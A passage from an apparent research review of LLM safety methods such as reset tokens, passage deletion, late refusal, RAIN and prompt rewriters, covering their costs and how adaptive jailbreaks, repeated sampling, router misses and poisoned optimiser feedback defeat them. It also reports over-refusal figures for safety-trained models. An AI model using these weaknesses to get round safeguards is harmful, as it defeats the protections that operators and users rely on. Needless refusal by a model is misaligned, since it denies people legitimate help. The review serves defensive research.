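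DPO deals with the second problem directly. Let v be the rest of the unsafe response after the fragment u. Both answers in the first kind of pair begin with u, so its probability cancels when DPO compares them:

log p(u, reset, y⁺ | x) − log p(u, v | x) = log p(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(v | x, u)

The remaining comparison is between resetting and continuing at the point where the model has to choose. Training increases the model's preference for resetting.

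The training seems to have made the model reset too readily. Llama reset on half of the test prompts, although the version without resets answered only 5% of them unsafely, so most of the resets probably cancelled harmless text. In one example, the model had already declined to write a tutorial on fake news when it reset and declined again at greater length. The second kind of pair does little to prevent needless resets, because its rejected answer ends in an unsafe response and is therefore worse whether or not the reset was needed. Zhang and colleagues mention a stricter pair, in which a needless reset leads to another safe response, but didn't try it. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, so the main drawback of needless resets is some delay on sensitive ones.

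The model also failed to reset during some harmful answers. When asked to write to an actor on behalf of a film director who wanted sex, it produced a page of threats.

### Deleting a passage instead of the whole answer

A full reset suits a request that the model should have refused, but it makes less sense when a long, useful answer contains one bad sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of accurate code with a single offensive comment, where a reset would discard all of the code.

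BSAFE trains the model to correct the passage instead. The model first produces a token that marks the start of a correction. It then repeats the harmful passage word for word, produces a second token and writes a replacement. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, and an operator can make any of these tokens more or less likely. For example, a medical researcher could switch off the rule against medical advice. This restores some of the flexibility that a developer loses by training the rules into the weights.

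Gemma 2 27B wrote the training data, 128,000 questions and answers that included harmful sentences and their corrections. To test the models, Sel and colleagues wrote 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned harmful, and had each model continue them. The ordinary chat version of Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully 52% of the time, compared with 45% for a version trained to reset and 9% for BSAFE. The comparison somewhat favors BSAFE, because the test answers had the same form as its training data. The reset version also followed the recipe of Qi and colleagues, whose examples go from harmful text into a refusal, so the 45% may not apply to the reset token.

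BSAFE left scores on two mathematics benchmarks almost unchanged, but its data made ordinary answers worse. When answers to general prompts from a model trained on that data were compared with those from a standard chat model, Gemini 2.0 rated the BSAFE answers better only 28.2% of the time. In a follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF), several of the same researchers (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) report this result and attribute it to generic, low-quality examples in the data.

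RLBF changes both the command and the data. The model produces one token for the category of harm and another for the number of preceding tokens to delete, so it no longer has to repeat the harmful passage. Sel and colleagues build the data, called BSAFE+, by taking a good answer from the model being trained and inserting a harmful passage at a plausible point. They then know exactly how much to delete and how the answer should continue, and the good text is already in the model's own style. With this data, ordinary answers were about as good as before, winning 49.4% of comparisons.

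### One answer through the training

In an invented example, a user asks for advice about a noisy neighbour. The model's good answer is "Talk to them first. If that fails, write to the landlord." The developers insert a harmful sentence in the middle: "You could also cut their power at the meter." That sentence has ten tokens, counting each word and the full stop as one.

In the supervised stage, the model reads the answer up to the end of the inserted sentence. It learns to produce the token for dangerous content, then the command to delete ten tokens, then "If that fails, write to the landlord." The user receives the original good answer. The paper's formula omits the inserted passage from the model's input, presumably by mistake, since there would then be nothing to delete.

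The model has to delete the right number of tokens. Deleting six would leave the fragment "You could also cut" before the next sentence, and deleting fifteen would also remove the advice to talk to the neighbour.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Another language model, the critic, checks them for harm and determines the reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
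| Gives only safe advice and deletes nothing | +1 |
| Suggests cutting the power and leaves the suggestion in | −1 |
| Suggests it, deletes it and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Suggests it and deletes it, but the rest is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless advice, such as talking to the neighbour | −0.5 |

With these numbers, the model should delete a passage when its probability q of being harmful is above 3/7, or about 43%, assuming the rest of the answer is fine and every correction succeeds. Deleting the passage earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and keeping it earns (1 − q) − q. Unlike the pairs used for the reset token, this scheme penalises every needless deletion, whatever comes after it.

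The scheme has two weaknesses. A response that corrects a mistake gets the same reward as one that makes no mistake, so the reward doesn't discourage the model from writing harmful passages as long as it deletes them. An answer that is still unsafe after a deletion loses 0.2, while the same answer without a deletion loses 1, so a model that couldn't avoid a harmful answer would score higher by deleting part of it.

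### What the deletions achieved

Sel and colleagues trained five models with between one and nine billion parameters, using about 800 GPU-hours for each. They tested the models on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, and on answers with a harmful passage already inserted. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the five models.

| Method | Harmful passage already inserted | Harmful request |
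|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Circuit Breakers | 13–18% | 17–21% |
| BSAFE+ data, supervised only | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| RLBF | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, interrupts harmful answers by controlling the model's internal representations, and tends to produce incoherent text when it does so.

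Supervised training was enough for the inserted passages, which look just like the training examples. It helped much less with harmful requests, where the model has to catch its own unsafe text. Reinforcement learning closed most of that gap, presumably because it trains the model on its own mistakes. Results for the reset token were much the same. Supervised training taught the models to recover from other people's unsafe text, but they needed a second stage to recover from their own.

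Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion tokens in a trained model to see how much the deletions contributed. The attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, or to 7% when they blocked the tokens only in the middle of an answer. So the model still writes something harmful in response to roughly one harmful request in six, then deletes nearly all of it. This is to be expected from a reward that treats correcting a mistake as equal to avoiding it.

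The critic didn't have to be very accurate. With one that was right 82% of the time, rather than about 98%, attack success on harmful requests was still only 2% to 4%. Unlike RAIN's self-evaluations, the critic's verdicts only guide training, so random errors partly average out. The model would presumably learn any errors that the critic makes consistently.

The effect on usefulness was negligible by the paper's measures. On four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, no score changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. But few of those questions would lead a model to delete anything, so the results provide little evidence about how often it would needlessly delete text when answering sensitive but legitimate requests.

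Later training can remove safety that was trained into a model's weights. The BSAFE paper tested this by fine-tuning a 9B BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples. When a constraint during fine-tuning protected only the first few tokens of each answer, the resulting model continued harmful openings with more harmful text 80.3% of the time. When the constraint applied wherever the original model was likely to start a correction, this happened 7.7% of the time. A developer can apply this constraint, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without it.

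### Stopping partway without deleting anything

A simpler approach is to train the model to stop partway through an unsafe response and refuse. Ordinary chat models almost never do this. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found that 478 of 480 refusals by the chat version of Llama-3-8B under six kinds of attack began within the first five tokens. They too attribute this to training data that places refusals at the start of responses.

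Their method, DeRTa (Decoupled Refusal Training), uses a harmful request q, a refusal r and a harmful response with tokens h₁ to hₙ. Training minimises

L = −log p(r | q, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log p("sorry" | q, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The first term trains the model to refuse after a harmful response has been cut off at a random point k, much like the supervised stage for the reset token. The second trains it to switch to "sorry" at every position in the harmful response, so a 200-token response provides 200 examples of switching instead of one.

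The second term reduced attack success much more than the first. On Llama-3-70B, four attacks that don't use the model's weights succeeded 63.6% of the time on average after standard safety training. Adding the first term reduced this to 55.8%, adding the second reduced it to 17.6%, and adding both reduced it to 11.8%. Perhaps supervised training would have worked better for the reset token, too, if each example had taught more than one reset.

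Averaged over all six attacks, DeRTa reduced attack success from 70.6% to 8.8%, while a combined helpfulness score fell only from 81.9 to 81.4. Because the model might give some of the dangerous instructions before it apologises, Yuan and colleagues also tried counting an answer as harmful if it contained any harmful step. Average attack success rose only to 9.5%. Most of the late refusals evidently came after an opening like "Sure, here are the steps:" but before the steps themselves.

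Over-refusal was a bigger problem. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look harmful, such as "How to kill a Python program?", needless refusals rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 examples from XSTest to the training data brought them down to 18.0% on the remaining questions, while average attack success rose to 13.2%. The improvement might be smaller for other kinds of harmless questions.

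The user also loses more from a false alarm with DeRTa than with RLBF, because a refusal usually ends the answer, while a deletion may remove only a sentence. Even after a correct alarm, the refusal can cut off useful advice. In the neighbour example, the user would read "Talk to them first. Sorry, I can't help with that" and never get the advice about the landlord.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, apply the idea to reasoning models. They argue that fixed examples can't cover the mistakes a model makes on its own, particularly as those mistakes change during training. In their system, a guard model finds where the reasoning turns unsafe. The system stores the reasoning up to that point, later restarts the model from there without deleting anything, and rewards a safe final answer.

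Training with Self-ReSET raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers on one set of jailbreaks from 56.0% to 95.1%. A rival method that used fixed unsafe openings reached 80.2%. The Self-ReSET model still answered 96.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 98.8% before training. Recovery was much less reliable when an attacker disguised the harmful aim within the reasoning. In that test, two other models trained with Self-ReSET gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time, although no competing method exceeded 10.5%.

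A model can gain some of this ability without retraining. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer. A safety-trained model then tends to refuse, as it would have at the start, but the operator needs control of decoding. *SafeRI* (2026), which is for models that read images, trains only a small adapter. The adapter writes a transition such as "I should stop here" and continues safely. SafeRI's detector can affect only later tokens, so the earlier text remains.

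### What the user sees

Most chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so users can read unsafe text before the model takes it back. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a safety check that catches a violation at the 200th token, when the user has already read everything before it. The software can still remove the text from the screen, which may be enough for an insult but does little about dangerous instructions, because anyone can record the text as it arrives.

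The alternative, which RLBF uses, is to hold some text back in a small buffer before displaying it. With a buffer of 40 tokens, the software displays each token only after the model has written 40 more. The ten-token suggestion about the neighbour's power would disappear before anyone saw it, and the user would notice only a slightly later start. But if the model deleted 100 tokens, the first 60 would already be on the screen, so the buffer must be at least as long as the longest passage the model might delete. The 18% result with deletions blocked suggests that the buffer would often be needed on harmful requests.

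A fixed buffer can't hide every reset from users, because the reset token can cancel an answer of any length. The operator must either withhold the whole answer until it is finished or accept that users will sometimes see an answer disappear.

DeRTa needs no buffer, so the user sees everything, including any text before the apology, and at least knows that the model stopped. A deletion inside a buffer is hidden from the user. This is less troubling than silently rewriting a prompt, since the user's question is untouched and the missing words were the model's own. But if the model deletes a harmless passage by mistake, the user can't tell that anything is missing or ask for it back.

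## What do these methods cost in time and computing?

Both RAIN and models trained to reset or delete their output take time to generate text that the user never sees. A rewriter adds a second model, which processes the prompt before the main model does. The table compares the time, computing, preparation and access that each method needs. The memory figures for the two rewriters assume that weights are stored at two bytes per parameter, which is common.

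| Method | Extra text generated | Extra wait before the first visible word | Extra memory | Preparation | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | The rewrite, and often a longer answer | Time to write the rewrite | About 14 GB | 14,395 prompt pairs; training a 7B model | Black-box |
| P-Aligner | The rewrite, and often a longer answer | 108 ms reported | About 6 GB | 10,000 search trees; training a 3B model | Black-box |
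| RAIN | Discarded continuations, and verdicts on them | Time to settle the first few words | Little | None | Token probabilities and control of decoding |
| Reset token | Cancelled openings | About 1 second on harmful requests | Almost none | 13,627 preference pairs; training the target model | Weights |
| RLBF | Deleted passages | Time to fill the buffer | Almost none | About 800 GPU-hours per model | Weights |
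| Best-of-N | N − 1 discarded answers | Time to finish and score every answer | The judge, if separate | None | Black-box |

### Measured delays

Li and colleagues timed RAIN on sensitive questions from HH-RLHF. It took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times with LLaMA-2 70B. They note that the ratio falls as models become safer, which makes sense because the search can stop early once a branch scores well enough. Ordinary questions might take less time for the same reason, but RAIN still runs a minimum number of passes for every few words.

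These ratios may understate the computing involved. A GPU can generate several candidate continuations together in little more time than one, but on a busy server that capacity could have gone to other users. Li and colleagues also say RAIN uses no more memory than ordinary generation. This claim leaves out Sentence-BERT, a small model, and the intermediate results for each branch, which the software must either store or recompute after rewinding. Still, RAIN is much faster than best-of-500, which took 500 times as long as ordinary generation.

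The reset token adds much less overhead. Zhang and colleagues ran their Llama-3-8B model on a single H100 GPU, using software designed to serve many users. On their harmful test prompts, the first useful token arrived about a second later on average, and useful tokens per second fell by about 12%. The model reset on about half of these prompts, so each reset probably added around two seconds to the wait. On ordinary conversations, throughput hardly changed and the delay was small.

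Resetting was also a better use of computing than generating a second answer. When Zhang and colleagues sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, the Llama model without resets gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time, and the one with resets 2.8%. Generating one answer with resets was safer than generating two without them and keeping the safer one.

### Paying before or during use

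RAIN needs extra computing for every answer, while RLBF does most of its extra computing during training. The 800 GPU-hours of training equal 2.88 million GPU-seconds. Suppose an ordinary answer takes one GPU-second and RAIN adds three more. RAIN's extra GPU time would then match RLBF's training time after 960,000 answers. A popular chatbot might produce that many in a day, while a small research group might never do so. This comparison is rough because Li and colleagues timed RAIN on much larger models than those Sel and colleagues trained.

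Li and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by generating safe answers with RAIN and then training the model on them, but they leave this for future work. The search would run only while developers prepared the training data, but the method would lose RAIN's advantage of leaving the model's weights unchanged.

The two rewriters needed very different amounts of preparation. BPO needed roughly one ChatGPT rewrite for each training pair. P-Aligner's searches could have required up to 200,000 GPT-4 rewrites and 600,000 answers. The actual number of rewrites was at least 104,602, because *P-Aligner* reports that many edits that improved a prompt's score. An operator can reuse the results of this preparation with several target models, which isn't possible when training a model to reset or delete.

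### The cost of one rewritten prompt

A simple estimate shows where a rewriter's running cost comes from. Generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, an approximation that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use to compare safety classifiers. So

computing ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated

Suppose a 7B rewriter produces 60 tokens and a 70B target model then writes an answer of 200 tokens.

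Rewriter: 2 × 7 billion × 60 = 0.84 trillion operations

Target model: 2 × 70 billion × 200 = 28 trillion operations

The rewriter adds 3% to the computation. If the rewritten prompt makes the answer 300 tokens long, the target model needs 42 trillion operations, 50% more than before. The total increase is then 53%, nearly all of it from the longer answer. BPO will probably lengthen answers somewhat, given the kinds of edits it makes. Users may welcome a fuller answer, but the operator pays for the extra computation.

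The proportion of compute that the rewriter adds also depends on the target model. With an 8B model writing 200 tokens, the same rewrite would add 26%. A 3B rewriter like P-Aligner would add 11% with that 8B model and 1.3% with the 70B model.

The estimate leaves out the computing both models need to read the prompt and the increase in computing per token as the text gets longer. It also doesn't measure time. If the rewriter takes 10 ms per token and the target model takes 30 ms, rewriting would delay the first visible word by 0.6 seconds. That is 10% of the six seconds needed for a 200-token answer, although rewriting added only 3% to the computing. The longer answer would take another three seconds to finish, but the user could start reading it in the meantime.

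*P-Aligner* reports an overhead of 108 ms, compared with 3,920 ms for a live search that uses a small local rewriter and 5,300 ms for one that uses GPT-4. These are probably averages over many prompts processed in parallel, since 20 rounds of rewriting and answering are unlikely to finish in five seconds.

P-Aligner also compared ordinary generation with rewriting on batches of 25 to 500 prompts. The relative overhead was largest in small batches and fell quickly as batch size increased. This helps an operator with a large backlog of requests, but each user still has to wait for their own rewrite. One measure was time per token, which makes a rewriter look faster if it leads to longer answers, because the overhead is spread over more tokens.

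### Making resets rarer

An operator can reduce the time and computing spent on resets by making the reset token less likely. The software adds a negative number, called a logit bias, to the token's score before turning scores into probabilities. A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ, so a bias of −5 divides them by about 148. This would lower a reset probability of 90% to about 6%, but one of 99.99% only to about 98.5%. The bias therefore usually prevents a reset unless the token's original probability was very close to 100%.

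Zhang and colleagues found that a bias of −5 removed most of the slowdown and left safety about the same, as expected if many resets were unnecessary. A bias of −20, which divides the odds of a reset by 485 million, doubled the rate of unsafe answers from 1.5% to about 3%. That is still below the 5.2% for the model trained without resets. Either the model still reset sometimes despite this bias, or the training had also made its first attempts safer.

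The operator can change this setting without retraining but has to prevent users from changing it, because anyone who can lower it could switch the safeguard off.

### Protecting only the risky requests

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so an operator can save a lot by using an expensive method only where it might matter. A router, usually a small classifier, decides which requests get the extra treatment. The average cost, relative to ordinary generation, is

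1 + r + f × e

where r is the cost of the router, f is the share of requests it selects, and e is the extra cost of protecting one request. If RAIN makes an answer take four times as long, e is 3. With a router that costs almost nothing and selects 10% of requests, the average rises by 30% instead of 300%. The selected users still wait four times as long.

The saving comes at the price of depending on the router. If it misses a share m of dangerous requests, the rate of harmful answers to such requests is

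m × h₀ + (1 − m) × h₁

where h₀ is the rate without protection and h₁ the rate with it. For LLaMA 30B, these were 17.8% and 3.0% in Li and colleagues' test. A router that missed a fifth of the dangerous requests would raise the protected rate from 3% to 6%. The real effect could be worse, because a request disguised well enough to pass the router may also be more likely to get a harmful answer from the model.

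In *HiRoute*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a router that uses the target model's internal representation of a request to estimate the probability that the request is safe. If the probability is above a threshold, the request goes straight to the model; otherwise, the system adds learned safety prompts, which are embeddings rather than words. Raising the threshold adds these prompts to more requests, which generally improves safety but can make ordinary answers less useful.

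Chen and colleagues' router also estimates which of four kinds of risk are present, such as cybercrime or violence, and mixes prompts designed for each. When they used only these specialised prompts, 71.0% of one model's answers were safe, compared with 91.5% for a single general safety prompt. The gap was also 20.5 points for a second model. They suggest that some requests didn't fit any of the categories well. The safe answers were more helpful with the specialised prompts, so the final system uses both kinds, and the general prompt still gives some protection if the router misjudges the type of risk.

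In Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic developed to block jailbreaks, the router is a classifier that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so Cunningham and colleagues could set the first classifier to flag exchanges readily. In one version, it used a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two therefore used 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43%, of the compute that the second would have used on all traffic.

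The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the target model's internal activations. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4B classifier. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

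The probe-based system used 3.5% as much computing as the researchers' version of the previous system. An earlier paper put the previous system's overhead at 23%, so the new one may add less than 1%. Customers with only black-box access can't build such a probe.

### How other safeguards compare

Classifiers can be fast because a model processes all the tokens of a prompt together but has to write one token at a time, and a classifier's verdict can be a single token. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports median times of 19 to 25 ms for such a verdict, excluding network and application delays. A small classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 53 ms on average end to end, though the slowest 1% of requests took at least 326 ms. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard that gives its verdict before explaining it, so the system can act after a median of 65 ms for text and 107 ms for images.

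In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared nine safeguards on the same type of hardware. Most added no more than half a second to harmless requests. Checking the request was faster than checking the answer with the same classifier, because an answer check has to wait for the target model to finish. Some request checks even saved time on attacks by blocking them before the target model wrote anything. But the faster checks also led to more over-refusal. The classifier WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts that look harmful when it checked only the request, and less than 5% when it also checked the answer.

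A classifier can also check an answer while the model writes it. With the monitor in *ADTGuard* (2026), the first token took 127 ms instead of 104 ms, and each later token took 21.1 ms instead of 18.8 ms. An answer of 1,024 tokens would take about 2.4 seconds longer, or 12%. Since checking every token can add so little time, most of the time RAIN adds probably comes from exploring alternatives and from using a large model as its own judge.

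These classifiers take less time and computing than RAIN, partly because they can block a request or stop an answer but don't write a safe alternative. An operator who wants one needs another method for the blocked requests, and a rewriter or RAIN could be worth the extra time and computing there.

### Models that reason before answering

A rewriter adds a smaller share of the total computing when the main model is a reasoning model. Suppose the 70B model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 200-token answer. The 60-token rewrite adds only 0.3% to the computing, and lengthening the answer by 100 tokens adds 4.5%. Users already wait for the reasoning, so they are less likely to notice another half second. But a request for more detail could also lengthen the reasoning, and 50% more reasoning would add 45% to the computing.

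The extra computation RAIN needs depends on whether it searches the model's reasoning as well as its answer. If searching takes four times as much computation as ordinary generation, a response with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer would need the equivalent of 6,600 extra tokens to search both parts. Searching only the answer would add 600, a 27% increase, but the model may already have planned a harmful answer in its reasoning, leaving few safe continuations to find. A reset also takes more computation if the model has to reason again before its second attempt.

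Reasoning can also slow down the safeguard. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a guard that reasoned freely took 170.7% longer per check than a version that didn't reason. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the increase to 34.9%. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GuardReasoner, which reasons before its verdict, was the most effective safeguard on average but had the longest delay and used the most memory.

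The delay matters less when the main task is slow. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. For each check, the guard wrote about 196 tokens and took 0.6 seconds. It ran just over four checks per task, which took 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time.

Written reasoning would be much less practical in RAIN, where the model gives two verdicts in every pass. If each verdict took 200 tokens of reasoning, ten passes would require 4,000 tokens before the model could choose its next few words. One possible solution is the guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), which reasons through a fixed number of internal steps instead of writing its reasoning out. This limits the computing each verdict needs, but it leaves no written reasoning for people to check.

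## Do the safety gains survive attackers who adapt?

Researchers have tested few of these methods against attackers who try to defeat them.

### RAIN has faced only static attacks

Li and colleagues ran an automated attack on three sizes of Vicuna. In one test, they prepared the attack separately for each model and request. In the other, they prepared it once, using the 7B and 13B models, and reused it against all three. The table gives the attack success rates.

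| Attack prepared on | How the target generated its answers | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | Ordinary generation | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| The target itself | RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| The 7B and 13B models | Ordinary generation | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| The 7B and 13B models | RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

When attackers prepared the attack on the target model itself, RAIN stopped about one in six of the attacks that succeeded without it on Vicuna 7B, and about four in five on Vicuna 33B. This difference is to be expected, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA and the smallest LLaMA models could hardly detect harm in their own answers.

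Both versions of the attack were static. Li and colleagues "do not claim robustness against adaptive attacks", and they say that testing it would require a new kind of attack, which they left out of scope. Such an attack is hard to design, which gives some protection, because an attacker's usual tools don't work directly on a procedure that branches, judges and rewinds. But researchers found that several defences for image classifiers had only made the attacker's search harder, and these defences failed once someone designed a better search.

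Nobody seems to have published an adaptive test of RAIN or BPO since, and the same is probably true of P-Aligner. The BPO and P-Aligner papers don't test any attacks. RAIN still appears as a baseline in papers on newer defences, such as *DoubtProbe* (2026), but a baseline usually faces the same attacks as the other methods, with none designed for it. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (2024) copies RAIN's rates from the original paper, although its own undefended Vicuna was more vulnerable than the original paper's (95% rather than 86%).

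The same comparison shows that a static result for one attack can predict little about another. With a defence that puts examples of refusals in the prompt, one attack succeeded 4% of the time and another 86%. There is no figure for RAIN against the second attack.

### An attack built for the reset token

Zhang and colleagues tested their reset token against an attack designed for it. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and knows about the token, but cannot type it into a prompt or change its probability. The attack could run for up to an hour on an H100 GPU for each request, about four times the compute of its standard version. They also tested the token against three existing attacks.

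| Model | Attack | Success without resets | Success with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Built for the reset token | 73% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | Best existing attack against resets | 84% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Built for the reset token | 82% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Best existing attack against resets | 82% | 60% |

Resets helped in every case, but the generic attack succeeded more often than the tailored one, which reached 21% on Llama and 27.5% on Gemma. Those two figures measure how good this particular tailored attack was. Someone who knows the defence can use whichever attack works best, so an adaptive attacker's success rate is at least 37% on Llama and 60% on Gemma.

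Zhang and colleagues suggest that the generic attack succeeded because its prompts look very different from anything in the training data. Another weakness is that the model sometimes gave a harmful answer even after resetting. Under that attack, Llama reset in 84.5% of its responses, yet 37% of attacks succeeded. These figures add up to 121.5%, so at least 21.5% of responses must have included a reset followed by a harmful answer. On ordinary harmful requests, the second answer was almost always safe, and the researchers assumed it always would be when they designed the tailored attack.

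As they note, an operator could replace the second answer after every reset with a stock refusal. That would have limited the generic attack's success rate on Llama to at most 15.5%. It would have helped Gemma less, because Gemma reset in only 23.5% of its responses. It would also turn every needless reset into a needless refusal, and Llama made many needless resets on sensitive requests.

Tailored attacks sometimes do worse than generic ones. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares tailored and generic versions of three attacks on eight defences, and the generic version did better in eight of the 24 cases. A defence may therefore survive one tailored attack only because that attack was weak.

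### Asking ten times

If a model's answers vary, an attacker may get an unsafe one by repeating a simple prompt. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt, resets reduced the share of prompts that got at least one unsafe answer from 66% to 16% for Llama and from over 80% to 39% for Gemma.

With resets, Llama gave unsafe answers 2.8% of the time when one answer was sampled per prompt. If every prompt and attempt carried the same risk, ten attempts would produce at least one unsafe answer 25% of the time. The measured rate was lower, at 16%, presumably because the failures are concentrated on certain prompts, but it is still nearly six times the single-answer rate. An attacker who can resubmit a request can pick the most harmful of several answers, the reverse of best-of-N sampling, which lets an operator pick the safest.

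Zhang and colleagues call these gains encouraging but say safety under repeated sampling remains well below what users expect. They conclude that all the models they tested, including those with resets, "are far from providing adequate adversarial robustness against jailbreaking".

### What happened to an optimised safety text

RPO, a prompt-based defence, has a worse record under attack. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) describes how to search for text that makes a model resist harmful requests. The developers generate attacks, adjust the text until the model withstands them, and repeat. The operator then adds the finished text after every user's prompt. According to the paper's theory, the protection may weaken against an attacker stronger than the one used in the search.

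RPO can also fail against attacks that don't adapt to it. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) reports a test on Starling-7B, using the text that RPO's developers had released for that model. RPO reduced one static attack's success rate from 100% to 78% and another's from 99% to 98%. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested RPO with attacks that did adapt to it, and two of them succeeded 96% and 98% of the time.

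This matters most for rewriters that only add a caution, as P-Aligner's harmlessness edits do. Like RPO, they leave the dangerous request in the prompt and rely on the model to obey the added text. An attacker can keep revising their own part of the prompt until the model follows that instead.

A rewriter that replaces the user's words, as BPO sometimes does, could make attacks harder because the attacker doesn't control the exact text that reaches the target model, and the rewriter may produce a different version each time. An attack that depends on a precise string of odd tokens would probably fail after rewriting. But an attacker can also search for an input whose rewritten version works as an attack, as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) note in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, citing earlier work on paraphrasing. Randomness in the rewriter slows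 this search but doesn't prevent it.

The closest available evidence comes from plain paraphrasing, in which a model rewords each request without having been trained to remove harm. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) used a 7B Mistral model to paraphrase 300 static attacks. The attack success rate fell from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. They point out that paraphrasing leaves a request in ordinary language largely intact.

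Paraphrasing worked better against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads for a user. In tests reported in *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it reduced the average success rate of one static attack from 70% to 14% across six tasks. But the model's average score on the same tasks without an attack fell from 54% to 30%, which means that much of the protection came from garbling the input.

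Neither group tested paraphrasing against an attacker who adapts to it. RPO's failure makes it unwise to assume that BPO or P-Aligner would withstand such an attacker, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

### The safeguard as a target

Every model added as a safeguard also reads text that an attacker can influence. A rewriter reads the attacker's prompt before the target model does, so text aimed at the rewriter could change what it writes. If the rewriter replaces only the harmful requests it recognises with safe ones, it may make a disguised request clearer and better organised.

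The first version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence included a router that let requests it classified as safe skip the other safeguards. It misclassified 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on that version. The researchers removed the router and applied the safeguards to every request.

When a model judges its own text, its blind spots carry over into the judgement. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) compares defences on Llama-3.1-8B against nine attacks. With self-evaluation, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 6.4% with a simple safety reminder in the prompt. But self-evaluation refused only 5.2% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 22% with the reminder.

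Robustness also depends on what the model reads when it judges a response. In Bayoumi and colleagues' system, the model reviews only the response, in a new context, so it doesn't see the attacker's prompt. RAIN's self-evaluation includes the conversation, which lets the model take the request into account, but an attacker could try to use the same prompt to influence both the response and its evaluation.

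Feedback gives attackers another opening when a prompt optimiser keeps learning after deployment. For example, an operator might let a model revise the system prompt to raise users' ratings of the answers. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of system with GPT-4.1 writing both the prompts and the answers. They ran 50 rounds of optimisation on harmful requests and compared the starting attack success rate with the highest rate in any round.

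| What the attacker could influence | Score used as feedback | Starting rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Requests only | Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Requests, including misleading text about feedback | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| Same, with a defence that marks off users' text | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% |
| The feedback itself | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |

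The first two rows matter even to operators who trust their feedback. With the helpfulness score, the optimiser produced instructions to refuse when given a batch of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this score partly rewards harmlessness, because the system became less safe when they replaced it with a correctness score. So an operator who optimises prompts only for useful answers could weaken the model's safety if enough of the requests are harmful.

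Corrupting the feedback did the most damage. GPT-5.1 started out safer, but its rate still rose from 1% to 24%. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and taking the highest of 50 rounds exaggerates small differences, but a rise of 48 points is too large for these limitations to explain.

BPO and P-Aligner are less exposed because their training ends before anyone uses them. An attacker would have to corrupt their training data or the models that scored it, which is conceivable because BPO was trained partly on volunteers' conversations and public votes. An operator who regularly retrained a rewriter on users' ratings would face a more serious risk, since one corrupted rewriter could affect every user's prompts.

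### Do layers raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders often reply that no safeguard has to be perfect, because an attacker has to get past all of them. If a rewriter and an output check each miss 20% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both. The second layer adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first.

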